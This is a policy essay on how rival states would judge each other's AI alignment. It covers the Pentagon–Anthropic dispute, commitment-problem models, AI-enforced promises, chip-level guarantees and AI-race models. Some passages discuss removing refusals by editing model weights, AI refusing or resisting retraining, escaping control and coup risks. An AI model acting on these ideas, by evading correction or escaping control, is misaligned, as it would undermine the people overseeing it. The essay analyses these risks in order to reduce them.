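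X could also remove the AI's ability to refuse. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the usual techniques for making it refuse. A government that held the weights could do this without the developer's consent.

Beijing could follow the dispute through public news reports. China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026) reported that the appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, also reported the US Justice Department's argument that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the Pentagon uncertain how it could use Claude and risk disabling military systems during operations. Chinese readers could see that Washington regarded a possible refusal as a defect in a weapon. In March, soon after the designation, the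 Chinese defence ministry commented on the American demand for unrestricted use.

Some evidence, however, suggests that a government may put up with limits on an AI system that is much better than the alternatives. The day after the department signed the designation, one of its senior officials emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Such tolerance would reassure Y only until another developer produced an equally capable system without the limits.

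The dispute also took place in public, because a private company was willing to sue. Y learned which limits X wanted to remove, and when. Y would probably have learned nothing if X had trained the AI in a secret government laboratory and removed the same limits there.

### The price of an AI that can refuse

An AI that refuses some of its government's orders is not intent-aligned with the government on those orders. Whoever decided which orders it refuses has some power over X's armed forces. If the developer decided, a general who gives an order depends on the judgement of a company's employees. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military cannot do without "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

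This objection applies even to a law-following AI, which would refuse only unlawful uses. The department asked only for lawful uses, but it also insisted that no supplier should have a veto over its operations. An AI that judged for itself whether an order was lawful would have such a veto, and the department would presumably want its own lawyers to decide.

Refusals can also be wrong. If Y attacked first and X's AI misread the evidence, it might refuse to help X strike back. This is the always/never dilemma again, with the AI's rule in place of the warhead's lock. Y could also provoke a mistaken refusal deliberately. If Y knew that X's AI would refuse to attack hospitals, Y could put a command post in one. If Y understands the AI's refusals well enough to be reassured by them, it may also be able to exploit them.

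X's government therefore has good reasons to want to be able to remove any refusal, and not all of them are aggressive. But a refusal that X can easily remove should do little to reassure Y. If X cannot remove it at all, X can no longer fully correct its AI, which should worry Y as much as X. For example, if engineers discovered that the rule against harming sovereignty also made the AI refuse to shut down an agent that had broken into Y's networks by accident, both governments would want to change the rule at once.

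A compromise would be an AI that refuses certain orders but never resists when its operators stop or retrain it. The state would also have to ensure that no single official could order the retraining. Patell and Guest suggest using institutions to make a sovereignty rule harder to delete. X could, for example, require its legislature to approve any change to the specification. This would slow down a reckless president, and a public vote would warn Y. The requirement would do much less if X's legislature also wanted the war, or if X kept a second model without the rule.

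## The view that aligned AI could make a state's promises believable

An AI that refuses certain orders protects Y only from those orders. Y may also want X to keep providing something, such as a share of the revenue from a disputed sea, and X may stop once it is strong enough to take everything. If X could entrust its promise to an AI that would honour it whatever X's later leaders wanted, Y might accept a bargain instead of going to war.

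### Why a growing state's promises are hard to believe

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is nearly always some division that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on such a division. Each may know its own strength better than its rival does and have reasons to bluff. They may also face a *commitment problem*, in which both can see a good bargain, but one will later have an incentive to break it and nobody can enforce it.

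Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot punish the other for breaking his promise.

The security dilemma arises largely because states cannot read one another's intentions. Fearon's argument assumes that states know each other's intentions perfectly and that their motives never change. Y's leaders could still have a reason to attack, because they would know that X will want better terms when it is stronger.

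Y is in the most danger when X is rising, and it may prefer to fight while its odds are still good. Fearon thinks this motive for war is more common than the gunslingers' fear of being shot first. He cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

### A two-period example

Suppose X and Y share a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner takes both prizes. Y would win a war today with probability 0.7, but X is about to deploy much better AI, so Y's chance tomorrow will fall to 0.1. War reduces Y's payoff by 0.1 whenever it happens.

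| What Y does | Today | Tomorrow | Cost of war | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fights today | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Keeps the peace, and X sets tomorrow's terms | 1 at most | 0 | None | 1 at most |
| Keeps the peace with a guaranteed share of 0.3 tomorrow | 1 | 0.3 | None | 1.3 |

Without a guarantee, Y's expected winnings from a war tomorrow would be 0.1, which the cost of the war would cancel. Y could not extract anything by threatening to fight, so it would get nothing tomorrow. Y would therefore do better to attack now, even if X gave up all of today's prize.

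X would like to prevent this. If war also costs X 0.1, X can expect 0.5 from a war today. It would get 0.7 by giving Y all of today's prize and 0.3 of tomorrow's. That deal is as good as war for Y, and if Y's share were slightly larger, both would gain. But Y knows that tomorrow X will be able to keep Y's share at no risk, so Y attacks.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) works out how much a rising state can credibly promise. The state will never accept less than it could get by fighting, so it can promise only the remainder. In the example, X could expect 0.8 from a war tomorrow, so it can promise Y at most 0.2. Y's total would then be at most 1.2, still short of 1.3.

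Under Powell's condition, war occurs if the rising state's prospects from fighting improve by more than the war would destroy. X's prospects improve by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, and a war would destroy 0.2, so the condition is met. If Y's chance of winning were going to fall only to 0.2, X's prospects would improve by 0.2 and X could concede just enough to keep the peace. War becomes likely when power shifts far and fast, and an intelligence recursion might cause such a shift. An online essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state has built one, mainly because of commitment problems.

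Powell also argues that the same mechanism can make it dangerous to bargain over sources of power. His examples include the Golan Heights, since whoever holds high ground is better placed to demand more. A large stock of advanced chips could be similar. If Y gave its chips to X to keep the peace, it would be less able to resist X's next demand.

### Entrusting the promise to a machine

Y has no reason to attack if something guarantees it 0.3 tomorrow. A sheriff could provide that guarantee, but no sheriff has authority over great powers. X might instead give up its own ability to break the promise. The economist Thomas Schelling, quoted by Patell and Guest, called it a paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...". In the example, X gains 0.2 by binding itself, because it avoids a war.

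Software offers a more exact way to do this. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program that chooses the player's move, and each program can read the other's code. Suppose the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma like the one in Herd's argument. One player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise betrays. The other player's best choice is to submit the same program, since any other would be betrayed. Both then cooperate, even though they play only once and no authority forces them to.

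Tennenholtz's players have two advantages that states lack. They can see what a program will do by reading it, whereas nobody can tell how a neural network will behave by reading its weights. They also can't replace a program after the other player has read it, but X could show Y a promise-keeping AI and then run a different one.

Rendall and colleagues write that AGI might enable countries to make binding commitments, citing works that include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse.

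An AI that reliably carried out a fixed instruction could supply the guarantee in the two-period example. X and Y might jointly build a system to run the ports and pipelines of the disputed sea, with the sole task of sending Y 30 per cent of the revenue. Y would then depend less on the goodwill of X's government, as long as X could not take over the system.

### Four ways to pay for a reputation

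X could also try to make its promise believable by sending a costly signal. Patell and Guest examine four kinds that the United States could use to convince adversaries that it would not destroy their independence, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. In their model, X is either restrained or aggressive, and only X knows which. X sends a signal, Y decides whether to attack, and if Y holds back, X gains the advantage and decides whether to use it.

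To illustrate the results with invented numbers, suppose each side would lose 20 in a war now and Y would lose 100 if X dominated it. An aggressive X would gain 60 from dominating Y, while a restrained X would gain nothing.

| Signal | When X pays | Example | Does it stop an aggressive X? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would hold it to | Only if breaking the pledge costs at least 60 |
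| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI follow its specification | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to pay for that research | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps the promise | A deposit held by a third country | Only if the deposit is worth at least 60 |

Sunk costs fail because an aggressive X gains more from avoiding an early war, since it expects to dominate Y afterwards. It would accept a cost of up to 80 to look peaceful, which is the 60 it hopes to win plus the 20 it saves by not fighting early. A restrained X would accept no more than 20, because above that it would rather fight. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore deter the restrained one too. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

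X's spending on alignment is also a weak signal of restraint unless X makes a public promise, because, as Patell and Guest point out, governments and developers want AI to follow its specification anyway.

Tying hands can work in the model, but the penalty for breaking a promise may be too small. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish one another by withholding later cooperation, which a dominant X might no longer need. This is the power shift problem described earlier.

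A stronger legislature could raise the penalty by forcing a president to defy it openly. But the law would need careful wording. Patell and Guest note that a 2014 bill in the US Congress defined significant armed conflict as combat operations involving members of the armed forces and lasting, or expected to last, more than a week. An AI-run attack that finished in an hour without any soldiers would have fallen outside that definition.

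Reducible costs depend less on anyone's opinion of X. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked its rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This arrangement could last indefinitely, whereas a deposit returned to X on a fixed date would deter X only until then.

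The penalty may again be too small, because powerful AI might make X so rich that it would hardly miss the deposit. Patell and Guest speculate that X could deposit something AI cannot make more of, such as prized historical artefacts, but it is hard to imagine a government giving up world domination to get them back. X might also take the deposit back by force, but the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw the attack on Y begin, so X would have to strike both countries at once.

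The type shift problem remains, because a restrained X might turn aggressive and break its promise. Patell and Guest calculate that Y should hold back only while the chance of this is no greater than Y's loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated, which with the numbers above is 20 divided by 100, or 20 per cent. A penalty large enough to stop even an aggressive government would solve this problem too, but it would have to outweigh the ambitions of future leaders.

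Y may not need a promise that lasts forever. Patell and Guest observe that Y might expect to catch up in AI or find another source of strength, so the promise would have to hold only until then. This makes a temporary deposit more useful than it first appears. If chips held abroad restrained X for five years and Y needed four to catch up, Y would have no reason to attack.

### Weapons and assets that enforce the promise

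X can still break its promise if it is willing to accept a penalty. Patell and Guest consider a foreclosure guarantee more reassuring because it removes that option. One example is the AI in the previous section that would always refuse to help destroy another state's independence. X could also try to build AI that cannot help, for instance because it is unable to design advanced weapons. But dangerous abilities may emerge as systems become more capable, so X would have to keep removing them.

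X could instead build the guarantee into its weapons. An *active shield*, an idea Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler, is a weapon with built-in limits on its offensive use. One kind would fire only after detecting an enemy attack. The locks on nuclear weapons discussed earlier show that a state can build limits into its arsenal, but they prevent only unauthorised use. An active shield would also have to restrict offensive use by X's own government.

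An active shield would also need to detect whether an attack was under way. X might feed it false evidence of an attack to unlock it, and Y might hide a real attack to keep it locked. A simpler limit would be harder to fool. Patell and Guest imagine a missile that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace, so it would need to detect only its own location. Either design would reassure Y only if such weapons made up most of X's arsenal.

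Another possibility is *automatic degradation*, which would damage X's own assets if X struck first. For example, a device might cut the power to X's military data centres when it detected an attack by X. Y would then have a reason to fake such an attack, since a convincing fake could shut down X's systems at no risk to Y. X would presumably want a way to override the device, and Y would worry about how X might use it.

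Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the UN resolution that accompanied the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party to the agreement complained of serious violations, sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. The sanctions still depended on governments to carry them out. The main attraction of using an AI is that it could avoid this weakness by controlling an asset directly.

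Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such devices today, and say it is far from obvious that it should. They recommend combining several weaker measures, which they think could be enough if adversaries remain unsure whether AI will give anyone a decisive advantage.

### The next AI must keep the promise too

State X will keep replacing its AI systems. If it promises rival state Y that its current system will not help attack Y, the promise loses its value when X trains a new system without that limit. AI increasingly helps to build its own successors, so the current system might even train the new one.

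Even if X's AI refused to help build a successor without the guarantee, X's human engineers could still build one themselves. Patell and Guest suggest that automatic degradation could also apply here, so that an attempt to build an unrestricted system would disable X's existing ones. This would require the device to detect the attempt, and it might miss a small secret project.

### Guarantees built into chips

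X's future systems will all need chips, so the guarantee might be built into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a small *guarantee processor* to each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and restrict what it would do in future. A physical enclosure would protect both, and the device would disable itself if anyone tampered with it. If the processor blocked any system without the agreed limit, the promise would still hold after X changed its AI model.

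Y would trust such a device only if X could not have hidden a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They therefore consider having rival states design the device together and justify every choice to one another. If the rivals cannot cooperate that closely, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and every chip would carry both. The chip would lock unless the two processors gave matching results, so a secret weakness in one would not be enough to defeat the device.

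The factories would also need monitoring, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If X slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the inspectors would have about a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. That would help against a plan to train a forbidden AI on a large number of altered chips. But Aarne and Petrie say that stealing a powerful model from the system might require only one altered device, which the inspectors would have a one in a thousand chance of picking.

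X could also avoid the guarantee by stockpiling chips that lack it. Aarne and Petrie propose registering those chips and the factories that make them, and expect national intelligence agencies to look for secret stocks. A later section considers how well rivals can inspect one another. Even if inspection worked, the chip technology may take several years to develop, according to Patell and Guest. A chip that blocked the most threatening uses of AI might still allow research whose results X could turn into weapons.

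### The machine must serve the promise, not the government

Intent alignment does not solve the commitment problem, because an intent-aligned AI serves whoever is in office. If X's president promised Y its 0.3 and had such an AI deliver it, the next president could order the AI to stop, and it would. Y would be no more secure than with the first president's promise alone.

An AI that keeps X's promise must take its instructions from the agreement, or from X and Y acting together, and X's government must be unable to change those instructions alone. Research on intent alignment would still help, because techniques that make an AI follow a president faithfully might also make it follow a text faithfully. But the research would reassure Y only if X used those techniques to bind the AI to the agreement.

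Such a machine would also need power that X could not easily take away. If it only managed payments, X could send soldiers to the port and sell the oil itself. To prevent that, the machine would have to control something that X needed, such as the chips running its military systems. X would then have an AI that it could not control where the promise was concerned.

X and Y might limit the danger by requiring both governments' consent to alter or shut down the machine. They could then repair a fault together, but neither could escape the bargain alone. This is probably the best arrangement for a promise with two parties, though it gives Y new leverage. If the machine began sending Y half the revenue by mistake, Y might refuse to allow a repair, or demand something in return for its consent.

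Agreements also leave things out. If X and Y agreed to divide oil revenue and someone later found a valuable mineral on the seabed, a human court could consider what the parties would have wanted. The machine could do the same, but X and Y would then both have to trust its judgement without being able to overrule it. A narrow promise, such as keeping missiles out of a certain area, would cause fewer of these disputes.

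### The same machine would make threats believable

States often ignore threats that would hurt the state carrying them out. Suppose X demands an island worth 10 to Y and threatens to shut down Y's electricity grid, which would make Y lose 50. Y could retaliate and make X lose 50 too, so Y doubts that X would carry out the threat and keeps the island. If X gave the order to an AI that nobody could recall, Y would have to choose between losing 10 and losing 50, and would probably surrender the island. Rendall and colleagues recognise that binding commitments could serve coercive diplomacy as well as cooperation.

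A believable threat can prevent a war. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Fearon reports that the warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate its resolve. If Russia could have proved that it would fight, Germany might have restrained Austria. But if that proof had been an irrevocable commitment and Austria had attacked anyway, Russia could not have reconsidered.

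Deterrence also depends on promises, because X's threat to punish an attack restrains Y only if Y believes it will be safe if it does not attack. An AI that could guarantee both the threat and the promise would make deterrence more stable. The danger is greatest if both states can commit themselves irrevocably to demands. X might commit its AI to shut down Y's grid unless Y gave up the island, while Y was committing its own AI never to give it up. Each would have an incentive to commit first, and if they did so at about the same time, X's AI would carry out the threat even though neither government wanted it to.

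A state that can make binding promises could also face new demands. X can now refuse some concessions by truthfully saying that it could not guarantee them. Patell and Guest worry that once the United States can bind itself, adversaries may pressure it to accept unreasonable commitments. They suggest that researchers focus on devices suited to modest promises, such as respecting another state's sovereignty.

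The design of the device can reduce the danger from threats. A missile that disables itself over Y's territory can help X keep a promise not to attack, but it cannot carry out a threat. An AI with authority to shut down Y's grid can carry out a threat on whatever condition X gives it. Y should therefore be more willing to accept devices that only prevent action than ones that can act on their own, though a promise to keep paying Y may need a device that can act.

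## Is a rival's controlled superintelligence as bad as an uncontrolled one?

If X cannot make its promises binding, Y has to consider what X would do with a superintelligence that only X's government controls. Some people think this would be nearly as bad for Y as a superintelligence that nobody controls, so X's work on alignment will do little to reassure them. Others think Y could live with a dominant X, and they should welcome that work. A 2013 model represents this disagreement with a single number.

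### A race with a number for hostility

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

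Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory (e > 1), but they leave this case out.

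If X is sure to win the race, Y's expected payoff is X's safety level times 1 − e, where e is Y's enmity. Raising X's safety from 0 to 1 therefore raises Y's payoff by 1 − e, which is how much X's alignment can reassure Y. This gain is 0.8 if Y's enmity is 0.2, 0.1 if it is 0.9, and zero if it is 1.

Enmity also limits how careful X can be without giving Y a reason to overtake it. Suppose X and Y know each other's capabilities and X leads by 0.3. If X's safety level is s, Y must set its own below s − 0.3 to overtake X. Y can then expect a payoff of almost s − 0.3, compared with (1 − e) × s if it lets X win. The two are equal when s is 0.3 divided by e, so if X were any more careful than that, Y would gain by overtaking it. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving its rival this incentive is its lead divided by e, or 1 if that is smaller.

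| Enmity | Highest safety X can afford with a lead of 0.3 | Chance of disaster | What Y can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | None | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50 per cent | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70 per cent | 0 |

Higher enmity therefore hurts Y twice, because X is more likely to cause a disaster and Y gets less out of X's safe victory.

The model gives every team the same enmity, but the calculation uses only the enmity of the team that is behind. The leader's safety therefore depends on what its rival expects from the leader's victory, not on what the leader thinks of its rival. This complicates an argument for racing by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. A bigger lead does make the leader safer in the model, but the lead needed for complete safety rises with the rival's enmity, from 0.3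 when enmity is 0.3 to 1 when enmity is 1. Aschenbrenner also wrote that those who have superintelligence will wield "complete dominance" over those who don't, a prospect that would raise Beijing's enmity.

X can try to lower Y's enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds sharing the winnings. In its model, the winning company promises part of its profits to good causes. Suppose enmity is 0.6 and the winner gives half its winnings to causes that its competitors consider 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. The competitors then behave as if enmity were 0.375, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 can maintain a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.5. States would find such a promise harder to believe, for the reasons Fearon gives.

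Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By their formulas, if two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 and both teams know both capabilities, the average chance of disaster is about 67 per cent at e = 1 and 42 per cent at e = 0.5. If neither team knows either capability, it is 50 per cent at e = 1 and zero at e = 0.5. Openness may therefore make a race more dangerous, though in practice X and Y will know something about each other whatever they do.

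### A safer AI that X uses sooner

In this model, somebody always builds the AI. X's precautions can only slow X down, so they never affect whether X uses a superintelligence. But the example of the cautious admirals suggests that a government may hold back a system it distrusts and use one it trusts. In that case, X aligning its AI could leave Y worse off even if Y's enmity is well below 1.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Y would suffer a harm of 100 if X deployed a superintelligence and lost control of it, and 60 if X kept control.

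| | Before X's progress on alignment | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that X would keep control | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Y's expected harm if X deploys | 80 | 64 |
| Chance that X deploys | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Y's expected harm overall | 32 | 51 |

The system is now safer for Y, but X is twice as likely to use it, so Y's expected harm is more than 50% higher than if X's engineers had failed to make it safer.

The result depends on two of the assumptions. If X's progress raised the chance of deployment only from 0.4 to 0.5, Y would be no worse off. And if the harm to Y from a controlled superintelligence were less than about 23, Y would benefit from X's progress even if it doubled the chance of deployment. So someone who thinks Y could live fairly well under a dominant X should favour alignment in either case.

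The answer also changes if the government would deploy anyway. If the chance of deployment were 0.8 both before and after X's progress, that progress would cut Y's expected harm from 64 to 51. The US Department of War's order to put speed ahead of perfect alignment suggests that this case may be closer to the truth for current systems, but an order about today's models is weak evidence about superintelligence.

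X's safety work could also affect its competitors' behaviour. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. Its caution is less dependable when the two are highly hostile. Hatz reports that, in this model, safety investment can hasten competitors' deployment. The added danger then comes from Y's haste, whereas in the illustration it comes from X's confidence. Both mechanisms are theoretical, and nobody seems to have measured either.

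### What "better dead than Red" implies

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that officials in an AI race would reason like Cold Warriors who said "better dead than Red". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they suggest that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. If several countries did this, it would amount to "global Russian roulette".

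The race model shows how hostile Y must be for this gamble to make sense. Suppose Y can either race recklessly and be sure of winning, or stand aside while X wins safely. Racing is worth 1 minus the risk of disaster, and standing aside is worth 1 − e, where e is Y's enmity. Y therefore does better by racing whenever the risk is smaller than e, so e is the highest risk of catastrophe Y would run to stop X from winning safely.

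Taken literally, the slogan means that e is at least 1. But an official whose enmity is only 0.15, and who therefore thinks losing control of AI would be more than six times as bad as losing to X, would still race at a 10 per cent risk of disaster. In reality Y could not be sure of winning, so the risk it should accept is lower, but its officials could still choose to race without thinking the two outcomes equally bad.

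The physicist Arthur Compton took nearly the opposite view during the Manhattan Project, when some scientists feared that the first atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire. He later said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. His enmity towards Nazi Germany was presumably as strong as anyone's in the ordinary sense, but in the model's sense it was close to 0, because he thought extinction was so much worse.

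Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call Compton's position extreme and expect states to reason differently. They assume *defensive realism*, the theory that states care above all about their own survival and security. On this theory, falling under an adversary's total control is as bad for a state as perishing with the rest of humanity, and no outcome is worse. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. Since the United States considers loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad, it takes the smaller risk and goes ahead.

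This is the same as setting e at 1, and the conclusion changes if e is lower. Suppose China would certainly keep control, and that going ahead carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe while holding back carries a 20 per cent chance of defeat. The United States should then hold back if it thinks defeat is less than half as bad as catastrophe. Two officials who agreed on every probability could still recommend opposite policies if they disagreed about how bad defeat would be.

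### Why restraint may pay even if defeat is the worst outcome

Katzke and Futerman do not conclude that the United States should race. They take the assumptions that make racing attractive, which are that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, and argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A state would have to overcome three dangers in succession to win:

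- *War.* A rival may take preventive action before the project is finished. If it can steal the technology, it may prefer to keep pace that way, but then the project wins no lasting lead.
- *Loss of control.* A system able to defeat every army would be a mortal threat to its own state if it escaped control. The advantage would also have to appear very quickly, because rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene, and a rapid leap leaves little time to develop methods of control.
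- *Concentration of power.* The few people who control the system would gain the same advantage over their own country, which would make a coup far more likely. A government that set out to defend democracy from a foreign dictatorship could end up losing it at home.

The second of these dangers matters when Y judges X's announcement. If superintelligence arrives suddenly, an obedient one would be most dangerous to Y, but X would also be least likely to keep it obedient. If progress is gradual, X is more likely to keep control but less likely to gain much power over Y. So Y might never face an overwhelming superintelligence that X's government firmly controls, though Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

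They describe the resulting choice as a *trust dilemma*, which has the same structure as Jervis's Stag Hunt. Advocates of racing usually treat it as a Prisoner's Dilemma, according to *Against racing to AGI*. The table shows what a state gains under each description. The numbers are the two papers' examples, and only their order matters.

| If the other state | Trust dilemma: hold back | Trust dilemma: race | Prisoner's Dilemma: hold back | Prisoner's Dilemma: race |
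|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 10 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Races | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the trust dilemma, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state should race only if it expects the other to race. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries could avoid a race by agreeing not to build superintelligence and checking that both comply.

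Y can therefore prefer an agreement to a race even if it gets no comfort from X's alignment. The agreement depends on how much X would gain by winning alone. Katzke and Futerman put this at 2, against 10 for mutual restraint, because the winner would face the three dangers. But progress on alignment reduces one of them. If X became confident that it would keep control, the value it placed on winning alone might rise from 2 to 11, and it would race even if it trusted Y to hold back. Alignment could thus turn a trust dilemma into a Prisoner's Dilemma. The risks of war and a coup would remain, but whether they restrained X would depend on how seriously its leaders took them. Leaders who expected to control the system themselves might not mind a concentration of power.

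Rendall and colleagues also argue that a race would be dangerous for everyone, because a state could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of superintelligence to the AI itself. They consider the last risk potentially far worse than the other two. They urge the United States to share its alignment research widely, since no state has an interest in its rivals losing control. That is true even at e = 1, where Y gains nothing from a disaster in X, but Y also gains nothing from preventing one, so it has no reason to spend money or give up secrets to help X. Their recommendation makes sense to a government that thinks, as they do, that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be much worse than a foreign one. They also warn that apparent success at alignment could make governments complacent, as decades without nuclear war have done.

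### An experiment with people who fall behind

All of this assumes that governments respond to incentives roughly as the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reported how people behaved in a simple race. Pairs of participants, recruited online, played rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned the player more in that round. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after every further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, far more than anyone could earn from the rounds.

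A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and a separate test of willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was imitation. People were considerably more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and they also tended to choose it more often when they were behind.

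The title overstates the evidence for its claim. The effect of race position in rounds after both players had chosen Safe was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In the first version, the coefficients for a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent point slightly the other way, towards more risk-taking by the player in the lead. Winners also chose Unsafe more often overall than losers, which is unsurprising because Unsafe is faster. Imitation is the safer conclusion from the experiment.

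The experiment also left out the feature that matters most to Y, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Players had no reason to care whether an opponent was careful. In a better test of Y's position, a disaster for the winner would ruin both players, and the experimenters would vary how much the loser keeps when the winner succeeds. If people took fewer risks when losers kept more, that would be some evidence for the race model's account of enmity.

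In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) used a simulation to study why competing AI companies move faster than they would under a common rule. They do so partly because each wants the prize for being first, and partly because each bears only some of the danger its speed creates. In his main scenario, which assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. When he averages over the order in which the causes are removed, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. If states resemble companies in this respect, making defeat less damaging would do more for safety than reminding governments that they share the danger. But Gan took the 75 per cent figure from a forecasting group's scenario and fitted the model to an assumed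 racing speed, so his results are only illustrative.

### How bad would defeat be?

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's Dario Amodei make the best-known arguments that a democracy must not lose the AI race. Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival would be at stake, and he feared that superintelligence could let a dictatorship last indefinitely. Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position the West enjoyed when the Soviet Union collapsed. Rendall and colleagues think the fear of enduring totalitarian rule is reasonable, because a superintelligence would be very good at coercion and manipulation, but they add that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator.

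Beijing could make a similar argument in reverse. Washington would like the dominance it had in 1991 to be permanent, but Chinese leaders see 1991 as the year the Soviet Communist Party lost its country. Delaney's account of how Beijing would see American dominance puts Beijing's enmity at 1.

A government and its people may also disagree about this. After 1945 the Japanese state lost its sovereignty for almost seven years and many of its leaders lost their positions or their lives, but most Japanese people lived longer and far richer lives than before the war. Poland under German occupation lost about a sixth of its population. The outcomes differed because the victors had different aims. Y's ruling party could reasonably put its own enmity at 1, while most of Y's citizens would put theirs much lower if X turned out to be a tolerant victor.

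Sceptics doubt that X could impose such a defeat at all. Fearon argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents. He and others also point out that even brilliant inventions must be procured and produced before an army can use them. He also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine.

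*Against racing to AGI* doubts that a small lead would be enough and adds that Y could close the gap by stealing X's model. People generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five means that a company could withstand a powerful state's most determined efforts. Military strength may also depend mostly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which X would still have to build.

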